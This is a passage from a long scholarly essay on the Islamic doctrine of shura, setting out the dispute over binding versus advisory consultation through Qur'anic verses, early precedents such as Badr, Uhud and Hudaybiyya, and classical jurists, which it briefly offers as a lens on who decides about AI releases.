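# Binding and advisory consultation (shura) as a limit on those who decide about AI

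## What consultation means and what is in dispute

Shura is the Arabic word for consultation. In Islamic law and political thought, it means asking others for their views before deciding a shared matter. Most writing on it concerns a ruler making a public decision on which the people around him have opinions. The arguments rest on two verses of the Qur'an, which jurists have applied to caliphs and sultans since the early centuries of Islam and reformers have applied to parliaments since the nineteenth century. Almost everyone in this dispute agrees that a ruler should seek advice, but they disagree about what he may do when he has heard it and is not persuaded.

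One view is that consultation is binding (*shura mulzima*), so whoever consults must follow the result, usually the majority opinion. The rival view is that it is advisory (*shura mu'lima*), so he must hear the advice but then decides for himself. The Moroccan scholar al-Raysuni calls advisory consultation "instructive" in *Al-Shura* (published in English in 2011).

The question bears on artificial intelligence because most of the people who will live with decisions about it have no say in them. The heads of a few companies choose when to make a trained model available to users outside the company (a release decision), and a few heads of state choose whether to permit, restrict or buy such models. The medieval commentator al-Qurtubi, whom al-Raysuni quotes, held that a matter whose benefit or harm reaches everyone calls everyone together for consultation. Applying the doctrine to an AI release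 is an inference, because al-Qurtubi was writing about the affairs of a Muslim community, the head of a company is not a ruler in the jurists' sense, and there seems to be no published ruling on an AI release in these terms.

### The two verses

Muslims believe the Qur'an is God's own speech, so jurists care a great deal about whom God is addressing and in what grammatical form.

Verse 3:159 concerns the aftermath of Uhud, a battle in 625 in which a Meccan army defeated the Muslims of Medina. God tells the Prophet Muhammad that he has dealt gently with his followers, that harshness would have driven them away, and that he should pardon them and pray for their forgiveness. God then orders him to "take counsel with them in all matters of public concern", in the words of Muhammad Asad, a twentieth-century translator and commentator. In the next clause, the Prophet is told to place his trust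 in God "when thou hast decided upon a course of action".

The Arabic, *shawirhum fi'l-amr*, literally means "consult them in the matter". Asad translates the single noun *al-amr* as "all matters of public concern", and takes it to cover every public affair, including the administration of the state. Some medieval jurists took it to mean war and little else.

*Shawir* ("consult") is a singular imperative, so the command is addressed to one man. The verb in "when you have resolved" is also singular, so the same man resolves, and the phrase does not mention the people he consulted. Readers who give the ruler the final decision start from this grammar. A classical gloss, available in English on the website Learn Quran, completes the phrase as a resolve "to carry out what you wish after counsel". The grammar alone does not require that reading, because it establishes who resolves but not whether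 he follows his own preference or the outcome of the consultation.

Verse 42:38 describes consultation as a practice of believers but does not order it. The verse is part of a list of the qualities of people whom God will reward: they avoid grave sins, forgive when they are angry, pray regularly and spend on others from what God has given them. The phrase *amruhum shura baynahum*, "their affair is consultation among them", comes between the prayer and the spending. Arabic can build a full sentence from two nouns without a verb, as it does here; the word-by-word analysis in *Council, Consultation, The Counsel* labels both "their affairs" and "consultation" as nouns. The tenth-century jurist al-Jassas went further and inferred that consultation is a duty, because the phrase appears alongside faith and prayer, which are accepted as obligatory.

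Verse 42:38 calls the affair "theirs" and places the consultation "among" them. Unlike 3:159, it mentions nobody outside the group who asks it for advice and then resolves. The historian Patricia Crone (2001), in *Shūrā as an Elective Institution*, gives 3:159 as an example of a man in authority consulting his subordinates and 42:38 as perhaps an example of consultation among peers who share power. She finds the meaning of 42:38 unclear from both the verse and its commentators. For comparison, she cites the theologian 'Abd al-Jabbar, who used the word shura to define a society with no chief.

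Much therefore depends on which verse a writer treats as the rule for government. Junaid Hassan's *What does Islam Want* sets out the view of the Pakistani scholar Javed Ahmad Ghamidi that 3:159 is not that rule. Ghamidi takes "them" in the verse to mean the Hypocrites, people in Medina who professed Islam while working against the Prophet and who spread accusations against him after Uhud. On this reading, God is telling the Prophet, as head of state, to remain lenient with that particular hostile faction. Later leaders may draw a lesson in forbearance from the verse, but in Ghamidi's view the principle for governing Muslims is in 42:38.

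Most writers reject this narrow reading. Al-Raysuni argues that the pronoun refers to the same people throughout the passage, so the Prophet must consult the people he treated gently, whom al-Raysuni takes to be all the Companions, the Muslims who knew the Prophet personally. He then extends the order to everyone who leads, because if a prophet had to consult, lesser men need to do so even more. Asad also takes "them" to mean the whole community and the command to bind Muslims at all times. However, in his notes he identifies the people the Prophet treated gently as the followers who failed in their duty at Uhud, then takes the same pronoun in the order to consult, two sentences later, to mean every believer. The pronoun does not prove this wider reading, though it may well be right.

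### Three questions that run together

Arguments about shura often conflate three questions: whether the ruler must consult, whom he must consult, and whether he must follow the result. "Ruler" here means the holder of supreme public authority, whom jurists call imam, caliph or amir.

There is now wide agreement that rulers have a duty to consult. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists belonging to the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, cites both verses in its 2015 resolution *Shūrā (Consultation) and Democracy* and declares that Muslims are obliged to observe shura. IslamOnline's *Persons in authority acting contrary to shura decision*, a fatwa (a jurist's answer to a question), calls it mandatory for the leadership. Al-Raysuni agrees for governors and presidents, but regards consultation about a person's private affairs as, in most cases, only commendable. He also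 quotes the medieval judge Ibn 'Atiyya, who wanted a ruler dismissed if he failed to consult people of knowledge and piety. The Tunisian jurist Ibn 'Arafa objected that no one else had ever held that view. Even Ibn 'Atiyya's statement covers only a ruler who fails to consult, not one who consults and then doesn't follow the advice.

The academy's resolution does not address that either. Its word "obliged" concerns a different matter, so it does not show that a king must obey his council.

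Sources disagree much more about who the advisers should be. One early report limits the order in 3:159 to Abu Bakr and 'Umar, who later became the first two caliphs (successors to the Prophet as head of the community). Ibn 'Atiyya's phrase "knowledge and piety" suggests scholars. Another fatwa, Islamweb's *Consultation in Islam*, refers to people of opinion and experience, which could include generals and merchants. Al-Raysuni wants the circle to be as wide as practicable, with women included on the same footing as men. He would narrow it where wide consultation is unworkable, where some people have already consulted on behalf of the rest, or where the subject is so specialised that only experts can help. He accepts both appointed and elected advisers, but gives election priority because appointment can decay into a ruler's personal control.

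A ruler who must follow the majority of his ten advisers, but who appointed them all and can dismiss them, may well be freer in practice than one who only has to listen, in public, to an elected chamber.

Binding and advisory consultation differ in whether the ruler must follow the result. Many jurists have held that a ruler must consult but need not comply. *The Holy Quran with Five Volume Commentary (Vol 2)*, a work of the Ahmadiyya, a movement that arose in British India and has its own caliph, takes this position explicitly. It says that the caliph must seek the advice of leading Muslims, but that the final decision is always his and he may reject what most of them recommend, in whole or in part. Asad reports the same view among Muslim scholars and rejects it as arbitrary.

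A duty to consult without a duty to comply may be arbitrary, but it is coherent, because someone can be required to listen before deciding without being told what to decide. A judge, for example, must hear both parties before he rules, and a judgment given without a hearing is defective, but the parties do not decide the case. Consultation can also serve purposes that do not depend on anyone's obedience. Al-Raysuni, who defends binding consultation, lists ten benefits of the practice, and he counts honouring and instructing the people consulted among its purposes even where the answer is already known.

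Al-Raysuni reports that most early scholars expected a ruler to learn from the discussion and then use his own judgment, while more and more contemporary writers say he must follow what most or all of his advisers agree on. He adds that binding consultation requires majority rule, because advisers seldom agree and a ruler cannot follow all of them. He counts the leader as one member of the group, so a leader whom every adviser opposes is in the minority.

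### Choosing a ruler and accepting him

Shura also has a narrower sense. Crone shows that in sources on the first caliphs and the dynasty that followed them, it normally means a procedure for deciding who is to rule. The participants deliberate to elect someone rather than to give advice.

Those who loosen and bind (*ahl al-hall wa'l-'aqd*) are the leading people of the community, who choose a ruler, advise him and in theory may remove him. The name comes from untying and tying a knot, and by extension from dissolving and making an agreement. In classical theory, they should be upright, know enough to recognise a fit candidate and have the judgment to prefer the best one. The theory prescribes no single method for choosing them, so later writers have been able to identify them with religious scholars, army commanders or members of parliament.

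*Bay'a* is the pledge by which a community accepts a ruler. Jurists treat it as a contract with duties on both sides. This matters to the dispute because the terms of such a contract could in principle include a promise to follow the majority of a council.

A consultative assembly (*majlis al-shura*) is a council or parliament named after shura. The name does not indicate its powers, since some of these bodies pass laws and others can only give a monarch advice that he is free to ignore.

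### What consultation cannot overturn

Supporters of binding and of advisory consultation agree that neither a ruler nor a council may set aside an explicit text (*nass*), a clear ruling in the Qur'an or in the example of the Prophet. They usually cite Qur'an 33:36, which leaves believers no choice in a matter once God and His Messenger have decided it. Al-Raysuni, although he trusts majorities, places such matters wholly outside consultation. Hassan, who also wants majority decisions to take effect, adds that a believer must refuse to obey a law that would require him to disobey God, and must accept the consequences of refusing. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy allows Muslims to borrow democratic mechanisms provided they leave behind the principle of "Rule of the People". Binding consultation therefore differs from popular sovereignty, because the majority that binds the ruler is itself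 bound by the text.

A Muslim state cannot consult about whether zakat, the obligatory alms, is due, but it can consult about how to spend the money. Al-Raysuni argues more generally that even a definitive ruling leaves room to discuss the conditions under which it applies, its timing and the obstacles to enforcing it. He came to this conclusion through a passage in the Qur'an that had long puzzled him, in which Abraham dreams that he must sacrifice his son, takes the dream as God's command, and still asks the boy for his view. Al-Raysuni reasons that the command itself was not open to discussion and that Abraham was most likely consulting about the manner, time or place.

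When no text settles a matter, jurists use *ijtihad*, or independent reasoning, to reach a legal ruling, for example by analogy with a case that a text does cover. A person qualified to do this is a *mujtahid*. A ruler who is a mujtahid has a much stronger claim to act on his own reasoning than one without that training.

Scholars disagree about whether consultation extends to religious matters. Some confined it to worldly affairs. Al-Jassas replied that God's order to the Prophet does not distinguish between the two, so consultation covers both wherever no text gives a ruling. The call to prayer is often cited as an example of consultation on a religious matter. When the Muslims first settled in Medina, they had no way to announce prayer times. One man suggested a bell, as the Christians used, another suggested a horn, as the Jews used, and 'Umar proposed sending someone to call out. The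 Prophet adopted 'Umar's idea. The jurist Ibn al-'Arabi concluded that the Prophet had sought his Companions' reasoning on a religious question without waiting for revelation. But al-Raysuni points out that Ibn al-'Arabi wrote in another book that the order to consult concerned war, since the Companions had nothing to contribute on points of law.

To apply the agreed limit, someone has to judge whether a text is explicit and whether it covers the case at hand, and whoever has that authority can take a decision out of consultation. Hassan, for example, defends two of Abu Bakr's most disputed decisions as caliph on the grounds that the Prophet had already settled both matters, so Abu Bakr had nothing to consult about and overrode no one.

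## What the Prophet and the first caliphs did when advisers disagreed

Muhammad led the Muslims of Medina from 622 until he died in 632. Four of his Companions then ruled in turn as caliphs: Abu Bakr, 'Umar, 'Uthman and 'Ali, who died in 661. Sunni Muslims call these four the rightly guided caliphs. Jurists treat the Prophet's conduct as a source of law and give great weight to that of the four caliphs, so both sides of the dispute cite cases from these forty years in which a leader and his advisers disagreed.

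The evidence comes from hadith (reports of what the Prophet and his Companions said and did, each with a chain of the people who passed it on) and from narrative histories with looser standards. The hadith collections Sunnis most trust are those of al-Bukhari and Muslim, two ninth-century scholars who tested chains strictly but worked some two centuries after the events.

### Badr

In 624 the Quraysh, the leading tribe of Mecca, sent an army against the Muslims. The Prophet wanted to march out to meet it, and he asked his men for advice. In al-Raysuni's account, Abu Bakr, 'Umar and al-Miqdad ibn 'Amr all spoke in favour. But all three were Emigrants, Muslims who had moved from Mecca to Medina, and the Prophet kept asking. His biographer Ibn Ishaq explains that he was waiting to hear from the Supporters, the Muslims native to Medina, because they were the majority of his Companions. He gave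 the order to march once their chiefs had promised to fight.

Al-Raysuni concludes that the Prophet would not go into battle without majority support. The story is a weak precedent because nobody in it opposes the march. A commander who depends on volunteers has good reason to ask whether they will come, whether or not he believes he must obey them.

The Muslims won and took prisoners, and this time the advisers disagreed. 'Umar's own account is in Sahih Muslim. Abu Bakr wanted to ransom the captives because they were kinsmen, the money would strengthen the Muslims, and some of the men might convert. 'Umar wanted to behead them. The Prophet favored Abu Bakr's view. The next day 'Umar found the Prophet and Abu Bakr weeping over a new revelation (Qur'an 8:67-69), in which God rebuked the Muslims for desiring "the fleeting gains of this world".

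So far this is a ruler choosing between two advisers, which advisory consultation allows. Al-Raysuni infers from two details that the Prophet was siding with a majority. The Prophet told 'Umar that he was weeping over what "your companions" had suggested, and God addresses the rebuke to "you" in the plural. The Tunisian commentator Ibn 'Ashur inferred that the Prophet had simply adopted the majority's opinion and so bore no blame.

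That inference is reasonable, but it means that God rebuked the majority's choice. Al-Raysuni answers that God rebuked the greed of those who wanted the money, not the policy of ransom. Either way, the episode does not settle who should decide, because a majority or a ruler can be wrong and still have the right to be followed.

### Uhud

When Quraysh came back for revenge in 625, the Prophet preferred to stay in Medina and fight from inside the town. Many of his men wanted to go out, including his uncle Hamza and the Medinan chief Sa'd ibn 'Ubada, who feared that the enemy would take staying for cowardice. In a report quoted in *In the Battle of Uhud, the Prophet of Allah*, the Prophet's cousin Ibn 'Abbas says that some who had missed Badr also hoped to earn the merit others had gained there. They kept pressing the Prophet until he put on his armour.

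This is the favourite precedent of those who consider consultation binding, because the Prophet acted on other people's opinion although he had a clear one of his own. But nobody recorded a count. Ibn 'Abbas speaks of "some of the people". Al-Raysuni writes of "a large number" when he tells the story and "the majority" when he draws his conclusion. *Sacrifice Your Opinion*, a modern retelling from Spirit of Islam, says that most of the Companions favoured staying but the younger men got their way. A modern retelling is much weaker evidence than a transmitted report, but Ibn 'Abbas's words do not contradict this one, so the Prophet may have yielded to a majority or to a minority that felt more strongly.

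The men who had pressed the Prophet to march out to Uhud regretted it and told him to stay if he wished. He refused, saying that a prophet who has put on his armour does not take it off before the battle. This supports the view that consultation is only advisory, because he rejected the last advice he received. Al-Bukhari, who often stated his own legal conclusions in his chapter headings, cited the episode in *The Book of Holding Fast to the Book and the Sunna*. He concluded that consultation comes before the resolve, and that once the Messenger has resolved, no human being may put himself ahead of God and His Messenger. Someone who believes consultation is binding can reply that a leader carrying out its result need not reopen it whenever his advisers change their minds.

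The Muslims lost the battle, and some modern writers say God let them lose to teach later Muslims that a majority does not bind its leader. In this reading, the Prophet had insisted on staying and the majority overrode him. Al-Raysuni quotes this reading in order to reject it.

Al-Raysuni replies that no source shows the Prophet insisting on his opinion; he gave it and then dropped it. Al-Raysuni also argues that leaving the town did not cause the defeat. The Prophet had posted archers on the mountainside with orders to stay there however the battle went. The Muslims were winning at first, but the battle turned when the archers came down for plunder, and they could have disobeyed orders wherever the battle was fought. Al-Raysuni adds that the Qur'an discusses the battle at length without blaming the decision to leave the town, and that the command to consult in verse 3:159 was revealed immediately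 afterwards.

His reply seems right about the cause of the defeat. Blaming the decision to march because it led to archers being on the mountain would mean blaming every earlier decision for every later mistake. The timing of 3:159 also counts against the idea that God was warning Muslims against consultation. But the verse doesn't show that the majority's opinion bound the Prophet, because it still leaves the decision to him.

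### The Trench

In 627 a coalition besieged Medina until the Muslims could see no way out. The Prophet tried to buy off the coalition's least committed member, the tribe of Ghatafan, with a third of that year's date crop. He had a draft treaty written but made it conditional on the approval of his Companions, above all the Medinan chiefs. Once the chiefs understood that the plan was neither a revelation nor something the Prophet wanted for himself, their spokesman, Sa'd ibn Mu'adh, refused it. He said that even when his people were pagans, Ghatafan had got dates from them only by buying them or as guests, and that now they would give Ghatafan nothing but the sword. The Prophet accepted his decision, and Sa'd struck out the text.

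This seems a better case for binding consultation than Uhud, because the leader had a plan in writing, the advisers rejected it, and he dropped it. Al-Raysuni says that the advisers represented the majority of Medina's Muslims. He also mentions, in passing, that the dates belonged to them. That suggests a narrower lesson, since a ruler who wants to give away other people's harvest needs their consent whether or not a council's vote binds him.

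The story is less reliable than the report on the prisoners of Badr because it comes from the biographical tradition, not from al-Bukhari or Muslim. One detail is also suspicious. Al-Raysuni says the Prophet consulted four chiefs named Sa'd, but biographers usually count one of them, Sa'd ibn Khaythama, among the dead of Badr three years earlier.

### Hudaybiyya

In 628 the Prophet set out for Mecca on pilgrimage with around 1,400 men, the figure in Hadith Unlocked's *nasai kubra:8789*. On the road a scout told him that Quraysh were gathering to stop him. He asked for opinions, and Abu Bakr advised him to press on. *Sahih al-Bukhari 2731, 2732* describes the treaty that followed, in a long account that goes back to al-Miswar ibn Makhrama and Marwan, who were small children at the time.

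The treaty's terms were humiliating for the Muslims, who had to turn back and wait a year for their visit. They also had to return anyone who came to them from Mecca, even a Muslim, and while they were protesting this, a convert who had been tortured arrived in chains. Quraysh also refused to let the document call Muhammad the Messenger of God. 'Umar asked the Prophet why they should be humble in their religion if their cause was just. The Prophet answered that he was God's Messenger and did not disobey Him. 'Umar put the same questions to Abu Bakr, who told him to hold fast to the Prophet. When the treaty was written, the Prophet ordered his men three times to slaughter their sacrificial animals and shave their heads, and none of them got up.

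The Treaty of Hudaybiyya is the strongest precedent for the view that a ruler may overrule his advisers. The Prophet signed it although almost all his companions opposed it and the decision was a matter of war and peace.

Al-Raysuni answers that the Prophet was obeying a revelation, so there was nothing to consult about. His evidence is the Prophet's reply to 'Umar and an incident before the talks, when the Prophet's camel knelt and would not move and the Prophet said that God was holding her back. Al-Raysuni dismisses as speculation the rival explanation that the treaty was a military ruse the Prophet had to keep secret, and adds that prophets do not make covenants as ruses.

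The evidence suggests that the Prophet believed God was guiding him, but it is weaker evidence that God had dictated these terms. In al-Bukhari's account, he says after the camel kneels that he will grant Quraysh anything that respects God's ordinances. He seems to have had a good deal of discretion within that limit, and if he used it to accept these terms, he did so against his advisers' views.

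The Prophet did take advice from one person that day, his wife Umm Salama. After the third refusal he went to her, and she told him to go out, speak to no one, slaughter his own animal and have his head shaved. He did so, and his men followed.

Sahl ibn Hunayf, a Companion, later drew on Hudaybiyya in a dispute that involved no prophet. At Siffin in 657, where 'Ali's army faced that of the governor of Syria, he told the people around him to suspect their own judgment and reminded them that they would have fought at Hudaybiyya if they had seen fit. The report comes from al-Bukhari and appears in Hadith Unlocked's *The Book of Jihad and Expeditions*.

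### Abu Bakr's army and his war over alms

In *The Institution of Consultation during the Reign of Rightly Guided Caliphs*, the Pakistani scholar Islahi finds no case in which the caliphs consulted their advisers, received a majority or unanimous answer, and then acted against it. He says the same of the Prophet, which is hard to reconcile with Hudaybiyya unless the Prophet consulted no one there. Islahi's opponents dispute his claim about the caliphs by citing two decisions that Abu Bakr made after the Prophet's death in 632.

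Before he died, the Prophet had assembled an army for Syria under a young commander, Usama ibn Zayd, and raised its flag, but his illness kept it from leaving. After his death, some Muslims thought it reckless to send the army away. Abu Bakr refused to listen and said that he would not undo a flag the Prophet had raised. Islahi argues that the Prophet had already decided the matter, so Abu Bakr was carrying out an order and did not need to consult anyone.

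That defence doesn't fully support Islahi's position, because the advisers objected to the timing of the order, not to the order itself. Al-Raysuni's principle is that even a definitive ruling leaves its timing open to discussion. By that principle, Abu Bakr overrode his advisers on a question they were entitled to discuss. The number of objectors is unknown.

The second decision is much better attested. Several Arab tribes offered to go on praying but refused to pay the alms, and Abu Bakr resolved to fight them. 'Umar objected, quoting the Prophet as saying that he was ordered to fight people until they declared that there is no god but God. After that, their lives and property were safe except for what was rightfully due. Abu Bakr answered that he would fight anyone who separated prayer from alms. Hadith Unlocked gives the exchange with a chain that runs through the scholar al-Zuhri to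 the Companion Abu Hurayra. Al-Bukhari comments that 'Umar then came to agree, and that Abu Bakr disregarded consultation because he had the Prophet's ruling.

Islahi agrees and adds that Abu Bakr quoted a fuller version of the saying, in which the Prophet's order to fight named prayer and alms as well as the declaration of faith. That version would settle the question. But Islahi notes that his account rests on *al-Imama wa'l-siyasa*, a history attributed to the ninth-century writer Ibn Qutayba, and Crone marks that attribution as uncertain. In the exchange with the better chain of transmission, Abu Bakr reasons from the saying that 'Umar had quoted against him. The caliph therefore acted on his own reading of the text while his advisers held another. If this counts as a case where "the text had already decided", a ruler can escape consultation whenever he is sure of his interpretation.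 However, Abu Bakr persuaded 'Umar before the war, which helps the binding view.

### 'Umar, the land of Iraq and the plague

The Muslims conquered Iraq and Syria under 'Umar, and many soldiers expected him to divide the farmland among them as booty. In the eighth-century jurist Abu Yusuf's version, 'Umar wanted to leave the land undivided, tax it, and spend the money on garrisons and on later generations. 'Abd al-Rahman ibn 'Awf, one of the most senior Emigrants, sided with the soldiers, while 'Uthman, 'Ali, Talha and 'Umar's own son sided with the caliph. 'Umar then called in ten chiefs of the Supporters, five from each of their two tribes. He told them that he was only one of them and did not want them to follow his whim. He argued his case, and they agreed with him.

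Abu 'Ubayd, a jurist of the next generation, preserved reports in which 'Umar starts on the opposite side, wanting to divide the land, and 'Ali and Mu'adh ibn Jabal talk him out of it. Mu'adh warns him that the estates would pass by inheritance to a few people, leaving later Muslims with nothing.

The two versions contradict each other about what 'Umar first wanted, but in both he ends up agreeing with most of the advisers he consulted. Al-Raysuni argues that a man determined to act alone would never have opened the discussion, but rulers also open discussions to win people over, and in Abu Yusuf's version 'Umar picked the ten chiefs and spoke to them before they gave an opinion. The soldiers who stood to lose the land may well have outnumbered everyone he asked.

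Islahi relies here on the Indian historian Shibli Nu'mani, who describes a standing council under 'Umar that settled every matter by consensus or majority vote. One of Shibli's examples is the campaign of Nahavand in Persia, when some leaders wanted the caliph to command in person, the senior Companions advised against it, and he stayed home. Al-Raysuni, who wants the same conclusion as Islahi, says instead that the early Muslims paid little attention to how many people took part or how many stood on each side, as long as the general trend was clear. The surviving stories fit al-Raysuni's account better than Shibli's, because they include many speeches but no counting of votes.

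Al-Bukhari and Muslim both report a similar case from Ibn 'Abbas. Around 639 'Umar was on his way to Syria when he heard that plague had broken out there. He consulted the Emigrants, who disagreed about whether to go on, and then the Supporters, who also disagreed. He then called the elders of Quraysh who had emigrated around the time Mecca fell to the Muslims. They all told him to turn back, and he gave the order to do so. Abu 'Ubayda, his commander in Syria, asked whether he was fleeing from God's decree, and 'Umar said that he was fleeing from one decree of God to another. After 'Umar had given the order, 'Abd al-Rahman ibn 'Awf arrived and reported that the Prophet had forbidden people to enter a land where they hear there is plague.

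A defender of binding consultation can argue that 'Umar followed the only group whose members all agreed. But no report records how many people across all three groups held each view. 'Umar also chose whom to ask next and when to stop asking, and because his advisers were split, he had to use his own judgment at some point.

### Choosing the caliph

The same men also used consultation to decide who should rule. When the Prophet died, the Supporters met to choose a leader from among themselves, and Abu Bakr and 'Umar joined them. Someone proposed one leader for each group, and people began shouting. 'Umar then took Abu Bakr's hand and pledged allegiance to him, and the others followed. In a speech recorded by al-Bukhari, 'Umar later admitted that the choice had been hasty and said that God had kept it from doing harm. He warned that if anyone did the same again without consulting the Muslims,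 both he and the man he chose would risk death.

Abu Bakr consulted several leading Companions before naming 'Umar as his successor in 634. When others complained of 'Umar's severity, he kept to his choice and told them that he had appointed the best of them. Al-Raysuni stresses that the people then gave their approval.

'Umar, dying of a stab wound in 644, left the matter to a council. Crone has reconstructed how the early narrators describe it. He named six men: 'Uthman, 'Ali, Talha, al-Zubayr, Sa'd ibn Abi Waqqas and 'Abd al-Rahman ibn 'Awf. (Some lists have five names or seven, and most narrators say that Talha was away and came back too late.) They had three days to choose one of themselves. For disagreements, the narrators report rules that do not all agree with each other:

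| Division among the six | Reported rule |
|---|---|
| One or two hold out against the majority | The dissenters die |
| Two against two, or three against three | They resume their talks |
| Three against three, in other accounts | The side that includes 'Abd al-Rahman wins, or 'Umar's son arbitrates; losers who will not give way die |
| No agreement after three days | All six die |

None of this came into play. After two days of deadlock, 'Abd al-Rahman offered to drop out if the others would let him choose. They agreed, though in some versions 'Ali did so reluctantly. 'Abd al-Rahman asked each candidate whom he would support if he could not have the office, and also asked other people around Medina. Then, in the mosque, he asked 'Ali and 'Uthman whether they would follow the Book of God, the practice of the Prophet and that of the first two caliphs. 'Ali said he would as far as he was able.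 'Uthman said yes without qualification, and 'Abd al-Rahman pledged allegiance to him. If the story is true, it is an early case of a ruler accepting terms before he received the pledge.

Al-Raysuni says that 'Abd al-Rahman practically held a popular referendum. He draws on the fourteenth-century historian Ibn Kathir, who wrote that 'Abd al-Rahman consulted secluded women, boys in Qur'an schools and travellers from the desert, and found only two people who preferred 'Ali. In the accounts that Crone uses, 'Abd al-Rahman did most of his canvassing in a single night.

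Crone is sceptical of the details. The earliest accounts date from about a century after the event, and their writers knew that civil war had followed and took sides over it. She finds the death penalties somewhat implausible and says we will never know what happened. She still accepts that the council took place, because the narrators disagree about the men but take the institution for granted, and because they did not usually invent formal institutions, of which early Islam had few. She finds a parallel in 662, when three leaders of the Kharijites, a sect hostile to both 'Ali and the new dynasty, met in a house in Kufa and chose one of themselves because of his age. She infers that both groups knew the procedure from older Arabian custom.

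In her view, the procedure was meant to make rivals for power agree before they fought. The majority rule in the table, if 'Umar ever laid it down, served that end by silencing the losers. It binds defeated candidates and doesn't address whether a ruler already in office must follow his council. One man also made the final choice, after asking for advice.

### What later rulers can take from a prophet

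The Prophet gave way to advice he disagreed with at Uhud and the Trench. These are the only two clear cases of a leader doing so, and the clearest case of a leader refusing to give way also concerns him. How much we can infer from these cases about ordinary rulers therefore depends on how closely such rulers resemble him.

Al-Raysuni argues that because the Prophet gave up his own opinion for that of his Companions, rulers are far more obliged to defer to their advisers. The Prophet received revelation, had God's protection from sin and had no duty to follow advice, and rulers lack these advantages. Al-Raysuni makes the same kind of argument for the duty to consult. In his view, the Prophet's right to act alone, as he did at Hudaybiyya, ended with his death.

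The argument works well for the duty to consult, but less well for the duty to follow the advice. Someone who gives way without having to is being generous, and one man's generosity does not obviously oblige others. Al-Raysuni himself reports that some early scholars thought a prophet had no need of advice, so advice could never have bound him. On that view, his concessions at Uhud and the Trench show kindness and good leadership, and a later ruler does well to imitate them but breaks no rule if he declines.

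A leader who expects God to correct him through revelation also takes less risk in following a majority he thinks mistaken. After Badr, God corrected the decision about the prisoners within a day. When slanderers accused the Prophet's wife 'A'isha of adultery, he asked 'Ali and Usama what to do. Usama vouched for her, and 'Ali pointed out that there were many other women. The Prophet then waited until a revelation cleared her. No later ruler can count on such correction, whether he follows his advisers or his own opinion.

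The caliphs are a closer model than the Prophet because they received no revelation, but the evidence about them is incomplete. It is unclear whether Abu Bakr's refusals fall under the exception for explicit texts, and 'Umar ended up agreeing with his advisers, or at least with those he chose to hear. In a well-known description of how Abu Bakr judged cases, he gathered the leading men and ruled as they agreed, but the description doesn't cover what he did when they were split. It comes from Maymun ibn Mihran, who was born a generation after Abu Bakr died. Al-Raysuni also quotes Abu Bakr instructing a subordinate, the general 'Amr ibn al-'As, to consult his men and not to oppose what they told him.

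Both al-Raysuni and Islahi rely on a saying of the Prophet about what others should do, which avoids the problem of his rank. 'Ali asked him how to handle a matter on which neither the Qur'an nor the Prophet's own example gave guidance. In Islahi's version, the Prophet told 'Ali to put it to pious and learned believers and "not base your decision on your understanding alone". Islahi's translator could not find that wording in the collection Islahi cites, by the tenth-century scholar al-Tabarani, but did find a version in which the Prophet tells a group to consult jurists and the pious and not to adopt "the view of certain individuals". Al-Raysuni points out that the Prophet did not add that the leader should then decide. But the Prophet did not say that the majority should decide either, and a ruler who consults advisers and then rejects their opinion can claim that he did not decide on his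 understanding alone.

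## How classical jurists left the last word with the ruler

From about 750, jurists and commentators on the Qur'an turned the two verses, and the stories about the Prophet and the first caliphs, into rules for later rulers. Sunni jurists gradually settled into four schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and members of all four wrote about consultation before 1500. They disagreed about whether a ruler does wrong if he consults nobody, but nearly all of them left the final decision to him. Some made an exception for a ruler who does not know the law.

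### Whether the ruler had to ask

The commentators on verse 3:159 asked why God would order the Prophet, who received revelation, to ask ordinary people for advice. Al-Hasan al-Basri, a preacher who died in 728, answered that God knew the Prophet needed nothing from his Companions but wanted to set an example for those who came later, according to a report in Hadith Unlocked. The eleventh-century judge al-Mawardi listed four explanations: finding the right plan in war, winning over the Companions, the merit of consultation, and its value as an example.

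Al-Zamakhshari, a twelfth-century commentator from Central Asia, thought that the Prophet drew support from his Companions' opinions and raised their standing by asking for them. He also passed on a more political explanation, quoted in the Arabic study *Consultation in Islamic Law*, that Arab chiefs resented being left out of decisions and that God therefore told the Prophet to consult them, in case they found it hard to bear when he acted on his own opinion.

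These explanations lead to different duties. A ruler who consults to please people only has to listen politely, while one who consults to find the right answer has to take the advice seriously.

Al-Shafi'i, the founder of the Shafi'i school, who died in 820, compared consultation to asking a virgin about her own marriage, as the Prophet had said should be done. Al-Shafi'i held that her father could marry her off without her consent, so he read the saying as an instruction to put her at ease. His legal work *al-Umm* treats "consult them" in the same way. He reasoned that God gave the Companions no authority alongside the Prophet and obliged them to obey him, but that being asked would please them. He added that an adviser may know something the person asking does not, and that the practice was also an example for leaders without the Prophet's claim to obedience. Later writers often omit these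 further reasons and attribute to him the view that consultation is a courtesy.

The Hanafi jurist al-Jassas rejected the idea that God had ordered consultation merely to please people. He argued that if the Companions worked hard on a problem knowing that nobody would ever act on their answer, they would feel slighted rather than pleased. He concluded that their advice must have been able to change the decision. He also noted that the resolve comes after the consultation in the verse, and inferred that it resulted from the consultation.

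Al-Jassas did not take this argument as far as binding consultation. He held that if the Prophet reasoned for himself on a matter without revelation and disagreed with all his advisers, the Prophet would act on his own opinion. The advisers would have to give up theirs, although God would reward them for their effort. Al-Jassas thought consultation was a sham if the advice could never make a difference, but not merely because it was sometimes overruled.

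Fakhr al-Din al-Razi, a Shafi'i theologian who died in 1210, disagreed with the founder of his school about whether the Qur'an's command to "consult them" creates a duty. He held that it does, because a Qur'anic imperative is binding unless something shows otherwise. He reasoned that where no revelation came, the Prophet had to practise ijtihad, or independent reasoning, which grows stronger through debate. On this account, the advisers are there to improve the leader's reasoning, so it is natural that he makes the final decision.

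In the fourteenth century, Ibn Kathir, whom *Consultation in Islamic Law* also quotes, reported that jurists still disagreed about whether the Prophet had been obliged to consult his Companions. He wrote that the Prophet consulted them so that they would carry out their tasks with more energy.

The thirteenth-century Shafi'i jurist al-Nawawi thought that consultation had been obligatory for the Prophet, but said scholars agreed it was only recommended for the rest of the community. Shafi'i jurists counted it among the special duties that God had laid on the Prophet alone. Al-Raysuni reasons the opposite way, from the Prophet's duty to a duty on lesser men. However, al-Nawawi was writing about Muslims in general, and his remark does not clearly cover a ruler deciding for others.

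### The Maliki demand for removal

Ibn 'Atiyya, a Maliki judge in twelfth-century Spain, made the strongest classical statement of the duty to consult when he demanded the dismissal of rulers who fail to do so. He called consultation one of the foundations of the law and his demand "beyond dispute". Al-Qurtubi, another Maliki from Spain, copied the statement into his own commentary a century later, and modern writers usually know it from there.

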